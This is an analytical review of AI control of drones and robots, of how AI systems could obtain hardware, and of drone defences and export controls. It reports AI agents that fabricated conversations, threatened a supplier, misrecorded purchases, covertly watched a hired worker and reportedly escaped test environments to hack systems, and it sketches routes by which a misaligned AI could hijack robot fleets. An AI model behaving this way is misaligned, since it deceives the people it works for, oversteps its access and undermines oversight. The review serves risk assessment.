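The drone results fit the prediction from the robot dog tests fairly well. Models don't need to learn to keep a drone in the air, and the better ones can usually fly it to something they can see. They have more trouble working out where the drone is in a building, keeping up with movement and finishing jobs that take many steps.

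### Newer models and robotic arms

None of these drone tests included a GPT-6 model, and most of the evidence about GPT-6 Astra comes from robotic arms. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who connected Astra to a cheap arm with some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The result was very good after five rounds. This demonstration shows that Astra can do such a task but not how often it succeeds, and OpenAI employees have an obvious reason to share the successes.

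*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests of Astra by the AI data company Toloka on a real robot with two arms. On the harder of two tests of picking out an object, Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it chose movements directly from the camera pictures, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. Each attempt cost about $5, probably more than paying a person to do it, and the team had to adjust for delay.

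Toloka's result of 90% on a physical robot suggests that direct control of arms is improving quickly. It can't be compared directly with the 5.5% that Mythos Preview achieved in July, because the tasks and robots were different. But if the improvement continues, the advantage of machines that don't need to handle objects could shrink sooner than the July results imply.

The same experiment suggests that a higher-level control interface isn't always better. Toloka also gave Astra a list of ready-made movements to choose from, and Astra succeeded only 25% of the time, even though this was the simpler test. A higher-level interface helps when it handles something the model does badly, such as balancing, but it can limit the model when the list doesn't include the movement needed. A drone's usual commands, such as a direction or a destination, are flexible enough to avoid most of this problem.

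As models get better at controlling machines, it matters more whether they refuse dangerous requests. Leong (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*, reports on a safety benchmark in which leading models connected to a robotic arm carried out dangerous physical tasks up to 97% of the time. The 97% figure is the worst result, and a model might reasonably treat a doll differently from a person. But people trying to prevent the misuse of robots can't count on the model to refuse. The benchmark is much weaker evidence about what a misaligned AI system would do, because the models were doing tasks that people had set.

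### Isola's argument about connected robots

Engineers usually fit a robot with software made for that type of machine, and much of it runs on the robot. This makes adding intelligence slow, expensive and deliberate. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, argues that general-purpose models could change this. A model in a data centre isn't tied to one kind of robot, and companies have already built the infrastructure to run it. The robot would need no new motors, sensors or chips, and its manufacturer might need only a software update to let the model receive sensor data and send commands back.

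If so, any robot with an internet connection could become a tool for an AI model, as web browsers already are. AI control could then spread faster, because it could reach machines that people have already bought. Phillip Isola, a researcher at MIT, doesn't claim that the robots would do their jobs better than they do now. Robots controlled by general-purpose models still perform far worse than those with dedicated software.

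Isola cautions that the models take time to produce a response and that the internet connection adds to the delay. They may also be less reliable than established robot software, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. Isola suspects that engineers will overcome both problems. Owners would presumably have to give permission before a model could use their robot, but Isola notes that hackers might exploit the connection.

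Project Fetch supports the first part of this argument, since Opus 4.7 took only minutes to start using a robot dog, which had taken people hours. The drone tests show why the caveats matter. Most of the delay, for example, comes from the model, so a fast connection wouldn't solve it. In *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, Gorpynich (2026) measured a round trip of 51 milliseconds to a Tello drone, while leading models take seconds to choose a move. Gorpynich argues that drones will need to make most decisions on board, within milliseconds, and that this is difficult because the extra hardware shortens the flight.

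A model in a data centre may therefore be more useful for choosing what a machine should do than for reacting to events around it. That would be enough for many of the tasks that would give an AI system physical leverage. A camera drone that returns to its docking station, or a delivery drone on a fixed route, needs a new instruction only occasionally. For such machines, Isola's argument would imply that the main obstacle is access, because the machines are already in place and their built-in software can move them. The argument applies only to machines that accept outside commands, however, and a connected robot is still limited by its body. A model that took over a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, would gain little beyond a camera at ankle height.

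### What simulation, slow flight and one office floor can't show

Researchers can repeat a simulated test hundreds of times, but simulations leave out much of what goes wrong in reality. Navaratnarajah and colleagues acknowledge that MissionBench has no sensor noise, moving obstacles or opponents. Collisions also don't end a mission, though a real drone might not be able to continue after one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, had a collision on 4.3% of its steps and used about nine steps on a typical mission. If collisions were independent, about a third of its missions would include at least one (1 − 0.957^9).

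DroneCATS is the only one of these tests with enough real and simulated flights to compare directly, and the two sets of results match only moderately. Models that did well in simulation tended to do well in reality, with a rank correlation of 0.57 (1 would be a perfect match). But Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 64% in simulation to 45% in real flights, while the small model rose from 31% to 55% and overtook it. A tester who relies on a simulation that ignores delay could easily pick the wrong model as the most capable pilot.

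The flights in DroneCATS and Drone-Bench were also slow. DroneCATS limited its simulated drones to 1.2 metres a second outdoors and 0.6 indoors, too slow to keep up with a person walking normally. At 15 metres a second, a drone would cover more than 50 metres in the time Gemini took to choose its next command. Good onboard software could cope with that delay, but these tests don't show whether a model could write it.

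Anthropic and Andon Labs ran their tests on one office floor with a limited number of people, and none outdoors or in crowds. A model could do well there with software that happens to suit that building. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of GPT-6.2 Astra and other models that is designed to avoid this problem. Each model practises ten household and industrial tasks five times each with a simulated humanoid. It must then do the tasks in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. A similar test for drones would show whether the results from Andon Labs' office apply elsewhere.

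An office may be harder to navigate than the outdoors in some ways. No model could map an unfamiliar interior, but a drone crossing a field can get its position from satellites and fly well above most obstacles. None of these tests let a model enter a destination and leave the autopilot to get there, although delivery drones already work much like this. The results therefore probably understate how well current models could manage routine flights in open air, and overstate how well they would do in a busy street.

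All of these tests also depended on people, who bought the robots, charged the batteries and caught the machines before they broke anything. Nobody in the office tried to hide from the drone, shut a door in front of it or unplug the laptop.

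## Incidents and trials that bear on access to hardware

The models in the drone and robot tests started with a ready-to-use machine. An AI system outside a laboratory would first have to get hold of one. It could be given access, buy a machine, hire people to act for it, or take over a machine that belongs to someone else.

### Access that people grant

People already connect AI agents to machines for ordinary reasons, such as research or curiosity. A researcher at MIT Media Lab put an agent on a small computer attached to a display of 900 motorised pins that rise and fall to form shapes. The researcher gave the agent no specific task and asked it to explore what it could do with a physical form. The agent could write its own code and run it on the pins immediately.

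Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes an agent running on a small computer that a researcher wanted to use with a desktop robot. Told to set itself up, the agent found that the computer had too little storage and listed compatible drives to buy. The researcher plugged one in two days later.

What an agent can do depends heavily on its permissions. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 could only specify the contents of each well. The agent at MIT could change the program that drives the display, so it could move the pins in any way the hardware allowed. That kind of permission is harmless with a pin display, but with a docked camera drone it would let an agent watch people.

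Anthropic and Andon Labs expect people to loosen their supervision as models improve. They point out that people used to approve nearly every action by a coding agent, but within months were letting agents do long tasks with little intervention. Once a model flies a drone as well as a competent team could, its owner may start to see human checks as a burden.

War could add to this pressure. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest that a government short of capable staff in a long conflict might let AI systems take over intelligence and coordination work. They call their argument about loss of control the most speculative part of the paper. Ukraine's experience only partly supports this argument, since its army is short-staffed but still uses human pilots for most drones.

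Vermeer and colleagues compare a hacked robot to an insider threat, the security term for someone who misuses legitimate access. The comparison fits an AI agent with granted access even better, because the agent doesn't have to break in. If Isola is right that connecting general-purpose models to existing robots will become easy, a misaligned AI system might get hardware by doing its job well until someone connects it. But the owner could still revoke access, and would often be close enough to notice odd behaviour.

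### Project Vend

The best-documented trials of AI systems buying things involve shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so it never dealt with a real supplier.

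Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

Claudius also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Mistakes like these would quickly expose an AI system that was trying to acquire hardware discreetly.

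Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports much better results with newer models. Claudius largely stopped having loss-making weeks, and it opened shops in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

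Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase. People also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. The trial shows that a model could make most of the routine decisions in a small business while people controlled the money and did the physical work.

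### AI systems as employers

Andon Labs gave its next shopkeeper, an AI agent called Luna, more authority. Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. *On Running a Real Business*, an account in the shop agent's voice, lists access to a bank account, purchasing, a phone system and hiring.

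Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. But Andon Labs signed the lease (Blooloop, *Andon Market*) and is the workers' legal employer (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Luna could choose the staff only because a company with a legal identity could employ them.

Luna also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written.

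An Andon Labs agent running a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove or other simple machine to cook them. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which the agent suggested using a high-speed oven and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

*Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes the clearest example of an AI system hiring someone for a physical job. Andon Labs told Bengt, its office agent, to get a gym assembled. Within a week Bengt had found a worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched him through a camera and paid him. Bengt did not tell the worker that it was an AI or that it was watching him. The worker had guessed that it was an AI because it sounded like a bot on the phone, and he had no complaints. Andon Labs chose the goal and provided the premises, but Bengt handled nearly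 everything else.

### Marketplaces for errands

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill, location and price, and pay them for errands. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, 776,000 people had signed up. The agents usually work for a company or developer who connected them to the site.

Far more people seem to be offering labour than there is work for them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public listings on 20 February, when the site reported 539,000 workers, or nearly 1,800 per listing. One listing can ask for hundreds of people, and together the listings offered 12,049 places. The paper's figures for filled places are inconsistent, but they imply that at most about 2.4% were filled. The median pay was $25. The Decoder's *Journalist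 rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who offered his labour for $5 an hour. No agent contacted him first, and he had earned nothing after two days of trying.

About a third of the February listings were posted through software channels instead of the website. That suggests automation, but a person can use those channels too. The site labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every account that used the software channels, so its labels don't show which listings were automated.

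One account offered $90 for the design of a companion robot's shell, explaining "I need a body", and 31 people applied. The account's rapid posting suggests that software wrote the listing, but a person may have prompted the software. A working robot would also require much more than a shell design.

By 31 May the labels had become more varied. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman. A human label appeared on 676 and an agent or bot label on 72. Three-quarters of the agent or bot listings were for tasks in the physical world, compared with 45% of the human ones. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork, so a few busy accounts could explain the difference.

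The audit also can't show how much work people did. Posters or the site had already cancelled more than half of the 779 listings, and the public pages don't record completed work or payments. RentAHuman has handled jobs such as photographing shops, picking up supplies and organising a local event, according to its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator. Some errands probably succeeded, but nobody outside the company seems to know how many.

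### Agents that spend their users' money

Most people will encounter buying agents through consumer products. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. Meta has a rival agent called Muse. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

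An agent like this doesn't need its own identity, bank account or address, because it can use its owner's. That removes several obstacles to buying a drone, but it also makes a secret purchase difficult. The payment would appear on the owner's statement, and the drone would arrive at the owner's door, where somebody would have to unpack and charge it.

Money may be the easiest part of getting hardware. *I gave my AI agent $50* describes how an agent called Earendel made $880 in a week by selling digital products, enough to buy itself a small computer or a decent camera drone. But the owner ordered the computer, received it and set it up. This is the owner's own account, and many of the sales may have come from curiosity about an AI earning money for its own computer.

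AI agents that make purchases can also fail at ordinary tasks. Lichtenberg describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and wasn't fooled by a forged letter of authority. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event.

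| Trial | What the AI system did | What people or companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Chose products, found suppliers and set prices | Approved purchases, delivered goods and stocked shelves |
| Andon Market | Ordered stock, hired two workers and managed them | Signed the lease, employed the workers and ran the shop floor |
| Bengt's gym | Found, instructed, watched and paid a worker | Set the goal, provided the premises and assembled the gym |
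| Earendel's computer | Earned the money | Ordered, received and installed the computer |

In all four trials, the people who could have stopped the agent wanted it to succeed. The trials are therefore good evidence that AI systems can organise purchases and physical work, but much weaker evidence that they could do so against their owners' wishes.

### Security flaws in fleets of consumer robots

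Taking over a robot avoids some of these problems. Its owner has already bought it, found a place for it and set up charging. The owner will probably keep maintaining it as long as they don't notice anything wrong.

In February 2026 The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal had accidentally gained access to about 7,000 DJI Romo robot vacuums in 24 countries. He had wanted to steer his own Romo with a game controller and had used an AI coding assistant to build an app for it. In 2025 security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed two problems in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum reported the second that September.

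| Robots | Devices exposed | What an intruder could have done | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 robot dogs | About 1,900 | Control the robot and see through its cameras | Unitree shut down the remote service involved |
| Newer Unitree robot dogs and humanoids | No public count | Take full control, and spread the attack to other robots nearby | Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out |
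| DJI Romo vacuums | About 7,000 | Drive the robot, watch and listen through it, and map the home | DJI sent out two automatic updates within days |

The vacuum case supports the concern that one flaw can expose thousands of machines at once. It also shows that an intruder can lose this access just as quickly, because DJI could fix the main flaw across the whole fleet. An intruder also can't choose where the machines are. Seven thousand vacuums in 24 countries is an average of fewer than 300 per country, so the chance that a particular person owns one is tiny.

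In 2024 Australia's ABC News reported that hackers had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities, shouted racist abuse through one in Minnesota and chased a dog with another in Los Angeles. A robot vacuum can do little physical damage, but an intruder can still use its camera, loudspeaker and ability to move to intimidate people in their homes.

Manufacturers already have access to the machines they update. Vermeer and colleagues worry that if Chinese companies dominate the US robot market, China could use the robots for surveillance or sabotage at scale. An AI system that gained control of a manufacturer's update service would have similar reach, without finding a flaw in each model.

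In these robot cases, people found or used the flaws. AI agents may be able to do the same. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that agents left test environments in 2026 and hacked into other systems.

### Has an AI system done this on its own initiative?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly known case of an AI system obtaining physical hardware on its own initiative and using it to cause harm, though a systematic search of incident databases might find one. The closest cases fall short because Bengt arranged physical work at people's request, and the people who hijacked the Ecovacs vacuums caused harm without, as far as anyone knows, an AI system directing them.

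The absence of known cases suggests that AI systems are not regularly using hardware to cause harm, because physical harm tends to leave evidence. When criminals in Mexico began using drones, the attacks soon appeared in records. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that cartel drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. A single case involving an AI system would be easier to miss, especially if the system worked through hired people or investigators blamed the machine's owner.

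How reassuring the absence is depends on how many AI systems have had a real opportunity. Suppose that n systems have had one, that each would independently cause harm with probability p, and that the public would hear of a fraction d of the cases. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with hearing of none, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − dp)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/(dn) when n is large. If 1,000 systems had the opportunity and every case would become public, p could be as high as 0.3%. If only half of the cases would become public, the limit would be 0.6%. With just ten systems and full publicity, it would be 26%. Copies of the same model are also likely to behave alike, so a thousand of them provide less evidence than a thousand independent systems would.

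Nobody knows how large the relevant sample is. There are ten million Muse accounts, but most of those agents have probably never had access to a robot or a reason to want one. It is also unclear how many agents have tried to hire somebody and failed, or how many robot fleets have flaws that only criminals know about.

The published cases aren't a random sample. Newspapers are more likely to report exploding eggs than a shop reordering crisps without trouble. Much of the evidence on buying and hiring comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that he doubted humans could do much better than an AI at running a vending machine, though the same article describes Vendo losing track of its orders.

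Incident databases have similar problems. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists Andon Market as a case in which Luna, the shop's AI manager, lied, watched employees and mistakenly tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. An AI wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. The shop is in the database partly because Andon Labs ran it in public and discussed its mistakes. A company that gave an agent the same powers privately might leave no record.

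## How well defences and controls on hardware have worked

Defences act against machines already in use, while controls on hardware, such as registration and export bans, are meant to keep machines away from dangerous owners. The war in Ukraine has produced a large record of how well defences work, but hardly anyone has published measurements of the effects of most controls.

### How defences stop a drone

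Most active defences start with noticing the drone, whether by radar, microphone, camera or a receiver that picks up its radio signals.

Jamming drowns out the radio link or the satellite signals that a drone steers by. One jammer can affect many drones at once, and enemy jamming brought down nearly a third of the flights that Jajcay recorded. Guns and missiles destroy the drone, though missiles reach farther and cost far more than guns. Interceptor drones are small, fast drones that chase other drones, usually with a person steering. Nets block a drone's path, and Ukraine has hung them over miles of road.

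Directed-energy weapons are the newest type of drone defence. A laser burns through part of the drone, while a microwave weapon overloads its electronics. Once the weapon has been bought, each shot costs little more than the electricity it uses. Israel has said that prototype lasers shot down dozens of drones in 2024. But most published results come from demonstrations, where the organisers choose the drones and the weather.

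### Ukraine's interception record in 2026

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range drones, which are much bigger than the FPV drones used at the front. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) compares how many Russia launched each week with how many Ukraine intercepted. Ukraine did well in the spring. Its interceptor drones flew nearly 55% more sorties in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, but its attacks then declined noticeably.

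Russia responded with jet-powered drones, which are faster than the propeller-driven Shahed. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July. The share of drones that Ukraine intercepted began to fall in June. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate this.

The defences have since partly caught up. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, reports that Ukraine intercepted about 55% of the 2,730 jet-powered drones that Russia launched in September. On 6 December Mykhailo Drapatyi, now Ukraine's commander-in-chief, put the current rate at 80% or more. He put the rate for ordinary Shahed-type drones at 95% to 100%, depending on the weather.

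For the people below, it matters more how many drones get through. That share fell from 45% to 20% for jet-powered drones, so each one became less than half as likely to get past the defences. But Russia could cancel out the improvement by launching 2.25 times as many (0.45 ÷ 0.20). High interception rates also offer less protection against a group than they seem to. If each interception were independent, the chance of stopping all 29 of the jet-powered drones that Russia sent against Kyiv on 2 December would have been

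0.80^29 ≈ 0.2%

Even at 95% it would have been only about 23%.

These rates come from Ukrainian leaders, and Drapatyi didn't say how many launches the 80% covers. Ukraine also gives units five times the usual reward points for downing a jet-powered drone, so they have a reason to overreport. Civilian deaths are a less favourable measure. The United Nations found that 95% more civilians died in October 2026 than in October 2025, though ballistic missiles caused some of those deaths.

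Israel's military has reported a much better interception rate, saying it stopped more than 99% of the roughly 1,000 drones Iran launched in June 2025. Those drones had to fly more than 1,000 kilometres, which gave Israel and its allies hours to shoot them down. Interception rates therefore depend on geography and the type of drone as well as the quality of the defence.

### What it costs to shoot down a drone

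In an article for the newsletter AI Frontiers, Felix Choussat (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, a US research group, writes that the United States is spending millions of dollars to intercept Shaheds that cost five figures each. The useful number for a defender is the cost per drone downed:

cost per drone downed = price of a shot ÷ chance that it succeeds

The prices below are approximate, and the success rates are invented to show how the calculation works. The last column uses CSIS's estimate that a Shahed costs $35,000.

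| Defence | Price of a shot | Assumed success rate | Cost per drone downed | Compared with a Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 | 50% | $5,000 | One-seventh of the price |
| Short-range air-to-air missile | $500,000 | 80% | $625,000 | 18 times the price |
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 90% | $4.4 million | 127 times the price |

Interceptor drones have reversed the cost advantage that the Shahed once had, but a $5,000 interceptor still costs ten times as much as a basic FPV drone. Choussat notes that armies usually save physical interception for more expensive drones and use it against small ones only as a last resort.

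Jet-powered drones have made Ukraine rely more on expensive weapons again. Manufacturers have developed interceptor drones to stop them but still have to refine and mass-produce the interceptors. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters down 40% of all jet-powered drones and that their missiles are in short supply. At September's launch rate, that would be about 1,100 drones a month, and if each took one $500,000 missile, the total would be about $550 million a month. The actual cost may be lower, since fighters can also use guns and cheaper rockets.

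A defender can save money by shooting down a drone with a missile that costs more than the drone, as long as the missile costs less than the damage it prevents. For example, a $500,000 missile might save a $5 million transformer. However, the defender may run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones.

### Why these rates don't carry over to a city at peace

Ukraine has organised much of its national life around air defence, with thousands of microphones listening for drones, crews on duty every night and soldiers who may shoot at anything that looks hostile. In a city at peace, most of what flies overhead is legitimate, and a falling drone or a stray bullet could hurt somebody. In the United States, only a few federal agencies could lawfully disable a drone until December 2025, when Congress gave trained state and local police some power to do so.

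In the best-known peacetime case, reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day in December 2018, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police never identified an operator. A drone over an undefended city would probably be much more likely to reach its destination than a Shahed over Kyiv.

But a private attacker faces limits that Russia doesn't. Harasym and colleagues report that the grounds of Russia's drone factories at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, grew by 340 hectares in a year, and a Chinese state-owned company supplied 46 tonnes of raw materials for making carbon fibre. In September about 1,200 of 2,730 jet-powered drones (45%) got past Ukraine's defences. An attacker with ten drones would get less than 1% as many through, even if none were stopped.

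Russia can also keep attacking after a failure and learn from it. It lost thousands of propeller-driven drones, saw what was stopping them and switched to jets. A private attacker whose first attempt fails has probably alerted the police, and arresting one person is much easier than defeating a country. An AI system acting alone would be in much the same position.

### The dispute over small autonomous weapons

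Specialists have argued since 2017 about whether small autonomous weapons could kill people on a mass scale. That November, campaigners for a ban released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which terrorists obtain tiny drones that can recognise faces. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, appeared at the end to call for action.

Paul Scharre, who had led the group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called the film "very much science fiction" in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), on the website of the think tank CNAS. According to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), which quotes the article at length, Scharre thought the film relied on four assumptions that were "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful":

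- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre did not dispute the technology, and accepted that nobody could keep crude home-made versions away from terrorists. Russell and three colleagues published a detailed reply. Scharre answered in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), on the CNAS site, that people who agree on what is feasible can still disagree about how societies will respond to it. Scharre (2018) expected more, larger and more autonomous drone attacks by non-state groups, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

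Russell's later statements are closer to this than the film was. He told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the barrier was mass production, not building a prototype. He wanted a treaty with inspections, like the one on chemical weapons, so that no company could openly make such weapons in bulk. Scharre replied in the same article that a growing threat gives people more reason to invest in countermeasures. In his 2022 essay *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell conceded that there was no obvious way to stop people from making small numbers of autonomous weapons. He thought these would be little worse than remotely piloted ones, and worried instead about very large numbers.

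Russell also argued that a small group could use far more autonomous weapons than piloted ones because it would not need pilots. This is only partly right, since piloting is probably a small share of the labour behind each flight in Ukraine, so software alone would not let a few people run a large fleet. Replacing pilots would matter more if all the drones had to fly at once, because the other work can be spread over time.

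Nearly nine years later, Scharre's forecast looks correct. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels and other groups have multiplied, and no such group is publicly known to have used drones to kill on a mass scale. His doubt about the film's first assumption now looks less justified, because governments make small lethal drones by the million. A Lawfare article about the film argued that mass production would not be difficult, and Ukraine has since shown this to be true. But people still fly most of these drones, and armies have not built them as weapons of mass destruction.

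Choussat's article reopened the debate in July 2026. It concludes that states competing to beat each other's defences will gradually create a new kind of weapon of mass destruction, one that weak states could use to deter strong ones and that terrorists might eventually obtain. Choussat's conclusion relies on three disputed premises. The first is that a weapon that doesn't need to tell soldiers from civilians requires much less sophisticated software than a battlefield drone. The second is that defences can protect particular sites but not whole cities. The third is that drones use such common parts that governments can't control their spread.

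The best answers came from readers of *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, the version that Choussat posted on the forum LessWrong. Several said that terrorists already have simpler ways to kill many people, but few use them. Others argued that the engineering would take repeated testing, which is hard to hide, and that intelligence services are good at catching plots that involve many people. One reader compared drones to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made older warships obsolete. Rival navies soon built their own or found other ways to fight, and the reader expects defenders to adapt to drones similarly.

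Choussat replied that terrorists would not have to engineer autonomous drones themselves. Once a few large armies mass-produce them, others could buy or smuggle them, as happened when Iranian Shahed designs reached the Houthis in Yemen. Choussat also thinks defensive drones would struggle because they would have to cover every place an attacker might choose. Another reader suggested that such weapons would be more useful to weak states trying to deter an invasion than to terrorists. Choussat agreed that they could deter, but worried that small regional wars would become far deadlier.

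The critics seem to have the better argument about private groups building their own weapons, and the record since 2017 supports them. Choussat's case is stronger for weapons that states build and then lose control of or give away. Russell cites a UN finding that Turkish-made Kargu drones, which the maker advertised as able to attack autonomously, reached Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. The disagreement is therefore partly about what states will choose to build, which drone specialists have no special ability to predict.

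### Registration, import limits and sanctions

Since 2015 the United States has required owners to register most drones, and the register held about 800,000 in 2024. Most registered drones must also broadcast their identity, their position, and the position of the operator or take-off point. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began fully enforcing this rule, called remote identification, in March 2024. That June, the Government Accountability Office found that many police forces knew little about the system and that the FAA had done little to help them use it.

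Remote identification, like a number plate, helps police find a careless owner but depends on the owner's cooperation. When people in New Jersey reported mysterious drones in late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips and found only about 100 worth following up. Officials later said that the sightings included lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. Remote identification broadcasts had not let the public or the police quickly tell these apart.

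Software no-fly limits on drones have weakened. For about a decade, software stopped drones made by DJI, the market leader, from taking off in many restricted areas, such as around airports. In January 2025 the company replaced most of these limits in the US with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, and said that responsibility lay with the operator. DJI could do this without anyone's permission because the limits were voluntary. The FAA has said for years that it receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, though it can't confirm many of them.

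DJI's attempt to stay out of the war was no more successful. It suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept flying its drones, which they could buy through other countries. A manufacturer has little control over what happens to a drone after a shop sells it.

In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones for sale in the US. It soon exempted some models until January 2027. Americans could keep the drones they owned, and shops could keep selling models that already had approval, so the decision did little to reduce the number already in use. Vermeer and colleagues worry that China could misuse robots its companies have sold, and the decision may eventually reduce that risk. It does much less to prevent misuse by buyers, who could also use an American drone to follow someone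 home.

The best data is on component sanctions, which let many parts through. Most of the AI-related parts that Bondar counted in recovered Russian drones came from US companies, despite years of export controls. Ukraine builds millions of drones a year despite China's ban on selling it key components.

The controls have still raised costs. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the price of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same goods sold elsewhere. If a $35,000 drone contained $5,000 of controlled parts, an 87% increase in their price would add about $4,000. That makes a large campaign more expensive but is unlikely to prevent one.

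Russia's success in evading sanctions is also weak evidence about what a private buyer could do. A state has front companies, friendly governments and billions of dollars, but a private buyer who wants a handful of drones needs none of these, because the purchase is legal and looks like any other. Controls might work best against a buyer between the two, who needs hundreds of drones. Russell proposes that manufacturers check who their customers are, as many DNA suppliers do, and that governments watch for people stockpiling components. Nobody seems to have tested this proposal, but it would catch an AI system that bought in bulk more easily than one that bought a single camera drone.

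### RAND's safeguards and the devices they would reach

The RAND proposals would make the robots themselves harder to misuse. Vermeer and colleagues would begin with secure design, so that intruders can't easily take control and a faulty robot fails safely. They would also give each robot only the sensors, strength and computing power its job requires, a principle from computer security called least functionality. Some robots would accept software updates only while parked and plugged into an authorised charging station. Others would have to respond to a radio signal by moving somewhere safe and shutting down.

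These safeguards suit some machines much better than others.

| Safeguard | Cheap consumer device | Specialised commercial machine | Home-built drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Useful, if the maker will pay for it | Most likely to work, since operators have a licence or contracts to lose | Only if the builder wants it |
| Least functionality | Often true already, to save money | Often true already | Only if the builder wants it |
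| Updates only at a wired station | Possible for devices with a dock | Practical for fleets that return to base | None |
| Safe shutdown by radio | Possible, but a mistaken signal could stop every unit | Practical, since supervisors can already land many delivery drones | None |

The biggest gap is in the last column. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that their design principles apply mainly to responsible companies, that malicious builders could ignore a ban, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many robots. Anyone building a drone from parts can leave out a shutdown receiver.

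Least functionality also protects less when the machine is already specialised. It stops a vacuum cleaner from becoming a weapon, but a docked camera drone needs to fly and see to do its job, and somebody using it to spy on people would need no other abilities. The principle works best on humanoids and other general-purpose robots, where designers can remove abilities that a particular job doesn't need.

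Limits on updates would make it harder for an intruder to take over thousands of robots at once. But DJI fixed its exposed vacuums within days through automatic updates, and a rule that slowed updates could have left them vulnerable for longer. Allowing updates only while a robot is docked would be a reasonable compromise for a vacuum that returns to its dock every day, but a poor one for a toy that spends months in a cupboard.

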